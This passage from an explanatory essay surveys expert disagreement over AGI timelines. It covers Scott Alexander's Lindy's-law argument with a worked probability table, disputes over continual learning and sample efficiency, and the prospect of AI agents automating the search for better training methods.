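A critic in the post's discussion accepts that intelligence may have a simple core but doesn't think this means AGI would arrive suddenly. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet getting from that idea to today's systems took many years of research. Developers could also combine a new method with language models, which would make the change more gradual.

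Bouchard, who wrote the Effective Altruism Forum post on unsolved research problems, thinks AGI is very unlikely within the next five to ten years and considers any later date a guess, because nobody knows how long basic research will take. Hassabis thinks AGI is possible within five years, though his list of missing pieces has a lot in common with Bouchard's. They disagree mostly about how hard the problems are. People who expect faster progress point out that in 2018 almost nobody would have believed that language models could win medals at the mathematics olympiad within seven years.

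Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, agrees that models lack sample efficiency and continual learning but doubts that the first AGI would need either. Developers now use reinforcement learning to add particular skills, and models might learn to do this themselves. To learn an unfamiliar job, a model would write its own practice tasks and train on them. It would learn far less efficiently than a person but could make far more attempts. Nesov thinks that this method could produce a limited AGI at sufficient scale. This depends on the model being able to write accurate practice tasks for work it doesn't yet understand.

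### Whether a new paradigm means a long wait

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander grants for the sake of argument that language models can't become AGI, but argues that this doesn't mean AGI is far away. He suggests the missing idea could be as big as the transformer, which is nine years old, or as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010.

He then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. If the last big advance came nine years ago, the next should take about nine more. He also estimates a 25% chance that an advance as big as the transformer will come within three years, and a 25% chance of one as big as deep learning within five.

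His figures match a standard version of the rule. Suppose the wait has lasted *T* years and we have no idea whether we are near its beginning or its end. The chance that it will end within another *t* years is then

*t* ÷ (*T* + *t*)

With *T* = 9 and *t* = 3, this is 3/12, or 25%. The table gives Alexander's two cases and two others that use the same formula.

| Waiting for | Years so far | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
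|---|---|---|---|---|
| An advance as big as chain of thought | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| An advance as big as the transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| An advance as big as deep learning | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| A cure for catastrophic forgetting | 35 | 12 years | 35 years | 105 years |

Alexander thinks the real waits will be shorter because the number of AI researchers is growing quickly and AI systems will increasingly help them. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and the computers for a new method already exist.

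The last row of the table supports a serious objection. Alexander measures the time since the last big advance of any kind, but AGI may need one particular advance. Researchers first observed catastrophic forgetting more than 35 years ago and have been looking for a cure ever since, so applying Alexander's rule to that problem gives a much longer wait. If AGI needs two separate breakthroughs, as Hassabis thinks it might, the wait could be longer still. The rule also gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for another advance as big as the transformer, so a late date is quite possible even on Alexander's own argument. His argument does refute the claim that needing a new paradigm makes AGI in the next few years almost impossible.

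Alexander's second argument doesn't depend on Lindy's law. He says companies won't risk much on new paradigms while scaling still works. If scaling stops working, he expects them to spend a few months trying ideas that are already available, after which progress will continue from where language models left off, at about the same rate. The best forecast would therefore be to extend the current trend, even if language models never reach AGI.

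This assumes that one of the available ideas will work. Byrnes thinks the crucial algorithm is still undiscovered. If he is right, a few months of trying existing proposals wouldn't find it. There is also little reason to expect a new kind of learner to start at the level language models have reached. It might take years to catch up, or it might overtake them quickly, as Byrnes expects. But LeCun, Sutskever and Sutton are already working on alternatives, and Hassabis says that Google DeepMind is pursuing new ideas and scaling at the same time.

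### Having AI systems find the missing method

AI companies hope to automate much of their own research, which could include the search for a better way to learn. If each generation of AI systems then helped build a better one, this would be recursive self-improvement. John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill joined Patel (2026) to discuss how close this is in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*.

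Bouchard says AGI can't invent itself, because people would first have to invent a system that can invent things. But a system doesn't need general intelligence to invent something. For example, the agents that beat the human speed record for training a small language model weren't AGIs.

As with that speed record, a program can score some of the results in the search for sample efficiency. A company could give agents 200 million tokens of text, let them change the training method, and score each method by how well the resulting model predicts new text. The agents could try an idea without needing to judge first whether it was promising.

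If one idea in 10,000 is a real breakthrough and a small test costs $100, testing 10,000 ideas would cost $1 million, which a large company could easily afford. But if the test wrongly passes 1% of the bad ideas, about 100 of them will pass along with the good one, and someone must decide which to try at full scale, where each trial might cost millions. The small test probably would make such mistakes, because many methods that help small models do little for large ones.

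That choice requires research taste, which Nesov treats as part of sample efficiency. Experts learn it from relatively few projects, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had little of it. Nesov thinks enough effort might make up for a lack of taste, once continual learning lets the agents build on their results.

Continual learning would be harder to find this way. Agents can quickly test whether a model remembers new facts without losing old ones, but to test whether it can develop expertise over years, as Byrnes requires, they would need either a very long trial or a short test that reliably predicts the long trial's result.

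### What would change their minds

Some of these disagreements are about checkable facts. Amodei has suggested that long enough contexts might provide the benefits of continual learning, while Byrnes thinks that no context or set of notes can replace lasting changes to the weights. A developer could test the prediction in Byrnes's thought experiment about a model that has never encountered linear algebra. The two sides also disagree about how much of the data gap comes from people's prior knowledge, and whether many trials can replace research taste.

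Several people have said what evidence would matter to them. Douglas forecasts satisfying continual learning by the end of 2026, although he and his critics may disagree about what counts as satisfying. Nesov says the field can't know which obstacles are real until it has run out of room to scale and then spent a few years building practice tasks for everything that might help. He expects scaling to reach that limit in the 2030s unless AI companies are earning trillions of dollars. Another participant in these debates would take it as strong evidence that AGI needs a new paradigm if language models haven't fully automated AI research by 2030 to 2032.

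LeCun judges intelligence by what a system does when it faces a new problem without prior training. He stated this standard in May 2026, when published scores on ARC-AGI-3 were still below 1%. The leading models' later scores on the benchmark's unfamiliar games meet part of his standard, though he could reply that a grid of coloured cells is far simpler than the physical world.

Bouchard thinks the proper way to follow progress is to read the research on each of the six problems and judge how far it has come, without relying on a benchmark score or any other number. This avoids mistaking a high score for a solution, but two careful readers could follow the same research for years and still disagree about whether anyone had solved the problem.
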